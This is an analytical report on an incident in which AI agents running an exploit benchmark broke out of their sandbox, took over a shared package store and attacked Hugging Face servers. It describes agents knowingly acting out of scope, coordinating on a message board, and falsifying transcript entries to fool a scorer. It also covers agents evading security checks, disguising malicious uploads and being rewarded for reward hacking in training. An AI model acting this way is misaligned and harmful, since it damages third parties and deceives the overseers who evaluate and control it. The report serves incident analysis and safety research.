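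The unsolved tasks have a close connection with the message board. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Impossibility may not have caused all of the difference. An agent that solves its task stops early and has less time to find the board, so a very hard but possible task might have had a similar effect. In either case, agents that couldn't finish kept looking for another way, and the package store was one of the few systems they could reach.

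The search then went on longer because the agents misunderstood how they would be scored. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without exploiting anything, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and thought the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. They therefore spent days trying to make a fake success look real, and broke into Hugging Face partly to learn how the scorer worked.

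If the agents had known that the scorer lacked the check they expected, many would probably have submitted the flag and stopped. Their mistaken belief may therefore have been a but-for cause of the attack, and it was reasonable because their instructions said that other approaches would fail. The scorer was also faulty because it would have recorded these cheats as successes and overstated the models' ability. Adding the check would have fixed the score but also given the agents a real obstacle to get around.

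These flaws explain why agents looked for a shortcut. They explain less well why the agents attacked another company, because many agents recognised that they weren't supposed to. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The researchers checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for this recognition and found it often. They never saw an agent conclude that the attack was an intended part of its task.

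The agents also didn't behave as if they were unsure and wanted guidance. Of the 533 that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. A search of all 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some said that it wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it. OpenAI might have got more warnings if it had provided an obvious way to report problems, but the agents made no effort to find a person, even though they worked hard to find routes to the internet.

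An impossible task wasn't enough by itself to make an agent use the board, either. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and has withheld the exact number. If it launched 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks, 6,000 to 8,000 of them had impossible targets. Even if every agent on the board came from that group, only 15% to 20% of the group used the board. Many of the others may have run out of time, since OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. To separate these effects, investigators would need the number of agents launched for each model, task and budget.

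### Faulty tasks during training

OpenAI's report suggests that flawed tasks had been shaping the research model long before July. In one training task, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It found a loophole in the set-up, copied the original and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

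OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from training and found that cheating became more common over the runs that contributed to the incident. In one of the research model's training runs, attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure increased. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. The model had also trained during the weeks when agents were using the original message board.

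If this account is right, ExploitGym triggered a tendency that earlier training had strengthened. Repairing the benchmark would leave that tendency in place, and it could reappear on the next impossible task. A rising rate during training doesn't prove that the rewards caused the rise, because the model was also becoming more capable and finding more opportunities. OpenAI could test whether the rewards caused it by training a copy without the faulty tasks. The outside researchers had no authority to examine the question.

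OpenAI reports that such attacks dropped sharply with its product instructions and harness, which suggests that explicit boundaries would have helped. But the result is preliminary, and OpenAI names ChatGPT's harness in one passage and that of Codex, its programming agent, in another. It also doesn't say which model it tested. It had locked away the research model by late July, so the result may come from a model with a weaker tendency to break the rules.

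### Capability overshoot: the model, the group and the walls

OpenAI's report gives no earlier estimate of the research model's ability that the attack could have exceeded. The ExploitGym runs were part of the effort to measure that ability. GPT-5.6 Sol did have a rating of "High", but its agents played a small part in the attack. One of them ran code on a Hugging Face server by reproducing a method that another agent had already used, which takes less skill than inventing it.

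The research model's agents showed considerable skill. They found several previously unknown flaws in the package store and invented new ways into Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the targets as "hardened production environments". If a developer had rated this model incapable of this, the rating would have been wrong.

The sandbox's design also relied on an unwritten estimate that agents could use a shared package store without taking it over. Agents took it over on June 26. OpenAI learned of this on July 5, closed the route the agents had used and restarted the tests two days later. Early on July 8, agents reached the internet by another route. The first takeover may have surprised OpenAI, but when it restarted the tests it already had evidence that its agents could defeat this part of the sandbox.

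Four other things made the agents more effective or their targets easier:

- Cooperation. An agent could leave its discoveries for others and could run experiments that would ruin its own chances. Some agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for tests that were likely to end their runs.
- Budget. Some agents ran for days, with far more reasoning than OpenAI's products allow.
- Disabled safeguards. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for the tests. It says its released safeguards would have flagged this activity, and Wijk and colleagues think they would probably have blocked many of the actions, though they didn't test this.
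- Weak barriers. The agents shared one package store, and many had shared the same login to it until the July rebuild. They found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally published, and they worked through a poorly protected test environment that someone else had rented from Modal, a cloud company.

Cooperation probably mattered most for the speed and size of the attack. The two main breakthroughs at Hugging Face came from individual agents. Early on July 11, one found a way to read private files, and about eleven and a half hours later another ran commands on a server. Other agents copied and extended each method. Less than 13 hours after the first command ran, agents had administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. With hundreds of agents trying and sharing what they found, a breakthrough that a single agent would rarely make became likely.

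Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached some milestones that even a long-lived agent working alone probably could not have reached, though they say it is hard to know how difficult those milestones were without further experiments. The group also wasted a lot of effort. Agents raised false alarms, overwrote one another's work and confidently predicted computer resets that never came. By July 13, the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer, which was the purpose of most of their work.

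An obvious experiment would be to run the same number of agents in a sealed copy of the environment, once with a message board and once without. If the isolated agents also broke in, the research model's own ability would be the main explanation. If only the connected agents did, a test of one agent would have missed the danger however well the testers ran it. OpenAI has the model and transcripts needed for this experiment but has not reported running it.

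### Concealment: what the agents hid, and from whom

The evidence that agents tried to deceive the scorer is very direct. Agents wrote out plans to make an illegitimate flag look legitimate, and those that had already seen the flag looked for ways to remove evidence of this from their records. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts expressed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria, were closer to 50%.

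Some also built working tools. The researchers found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts (at least 96). All of these entries were small tests, such as a command whose recorded output was a marker word instead of the real result. They show preparation for deception more than completed deception. The researchers found no agent that used the method to get a pass, but they couldn't rule it out. A large group of agents stopped abruptly early on July 12, probably because something outside shut them down, and some transcripts seem to be missing their endings.

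The agents didn't keep their plans out of their chains of thought, even though a scorer reading the full transcript could have seen them there. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. One possibility they raise is that OpenAI avoids training on this reasoning, so the models may have learned that scorers don't look at it. The written plans are better evidence because the agents weren't trying to make them look acceptable to a reader.

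Agents also tried to get past automated security checks at both companies. In the examples the researchers saw, the agents dealt with whichever check was blocking their next step and showed little sign of a long-term plan to stay hidden.

There is much less evidence that the agents hid from people. The clearest cases involved outsiders. Two agents wrote harmless-sounding descriptions for their malicious uploads to Hugging Face. Another chose a stolen account because it looked established and would be more likely to get a request approved. One considered keeping a method off the board, possibly because wider use would lead someone to fix the flaw. OpenAI also reports little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

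The agents had some opportunity to deceive OpenAI's staff, who were investigating the package store in early July, but the inquiry had almost no transcripts from before the July 6 rebuild. Nobody at OpenAI was questioning the agents during the main attack, so they had little reason to lie to anyone there. Their failure to report the attack isn't concealment by itself, since few of them considered telling anyone.

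Several limits kept the inquiry from excluding more:

- Its searches relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the first search for deception missed the falsified records altogether.
- Most transcripts were slightly incomplete.
- Very successful tampering would leave nothing to find. Wijk and colleagues consider this unlikely, because they would expect to see some cases between crude tests and perfect erasure.
- OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. By then agents had held administrator access to the store, so they could have deleted or changed messages.
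- The research model was unavailable, so nobody could test whether its account of events changed with its audience.

A search that finds little makes it less likely that agents were hiding from humans, but we can't tell how much less likely without knowing the search's catch rate. The days after July 13 are also a gap. OpenAI's timeline for July 19 lists the deletion of cloud resources that agents had created, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs, but doesn't specify whether agents or staff deleted them. If agents did, they may have been tidying up as usual or trying to remove traces, and their reasoning at the time might show which.

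### Where the accounts disagree

OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions, but the outside researchers, Wijk and colleagues, say the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding the scorer. Their analysts found that 97 of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour were interested in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When the analysts had to pick a main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

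The two motives overlap, and nobody checked these labels in detail, but the wider evidence favours Wijk and colleagues. The agents could already generate the correct flags, and many believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so a way past the check they imagined was more useful to them than the answers. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are trying to learn how to fool a scorer.

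A second disagreement concerns the falsified records. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a separate log, or if OpenAI disregarded harmless tests. Comparing the 96 affected transcripts with the logs the monitors received would resolve this. The outside researchers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

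OpenAI also attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their work. All three contributed, but other events in OpenAI's own report make them look less rare. Agents had been using the package store to get around missing files since May and had taken it over in June. On July 19, agents running a different unreleased model found material left behind by the earlier attacks and used it to regain administrator access. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models generally tended to create improvised message boards.

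Critics of the inquiry have objected to its scope more than to its findings. The Indian Express complained that OpenAI set the terms, and the choice of questions supports this. OpenAI added the question most likely to place some of the blame on the benchmark, while the agreement left out the questions most likely to place it on training or on the company's response. The inquiry's date range also excluded the earlier warnings and the later attack on OpenAI.

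However, OpenAI then published damaging evidence on several of the excluded topics, including the rewards for cheating in training and the decision to let the June run continue. It also invited the researchers back twice and gave them much better data, which exposed the falsified records. These actions are hard to reconcile with an attempt to suppress the main facts. But the account of training and of the company's response still rests mostly on OpenAI's word. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but a contractor that the company chose and paid is a weaker check than an investigator with the power to demand records.

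### Verdicts

The table includes knowing violation because the four explanations don't cover it, and it accounts for much of what the benchmark's flaws leave unexplained.

| Explanation | Verdict | Confidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Very unlikely. The goal arose among agents working on test tasks, and their instructions ruled out other approaches. | High | A check for human authors among the untraced messages |
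| Evaluation error | A major cause. Impossible tasks and a false belief about the scorer set off the search for a cheat, but they don't explain why agents went on after recognising the attack as out of scope. | High that it contributed, moderate on how much | Reruns with only solvable tasks, and the number of agents launched for each model, task and budget |
| Capability overshoot | Partly supported. The agents defeated barriers that OpenAI had relied on, but OpenAI knew by July 5 that they could take over the package store. | Low for the model alone, moderate for the group | An earlier estimate of the research model's ability, and a rerun of the same agents without communication |
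| Concealment from the scorer | Attempted on a large scale, with working tools but no known success in getting a pass | High for the attempt, low on whether any succeeded | The final submissions and the missing ends of transcripts |
| Concealment from people | A few weak cases aimed at outsiders, and no clear case aimed at OpenAI's staff | Low | Transcripts from before July 6 and after July 13, a random sample read by people, and tests on the original model |
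| Knowing violation | Well supported. Agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope, and very few held back. | Fairly high | A count across all the transcripts, and reruns with explicit limits on the original model |
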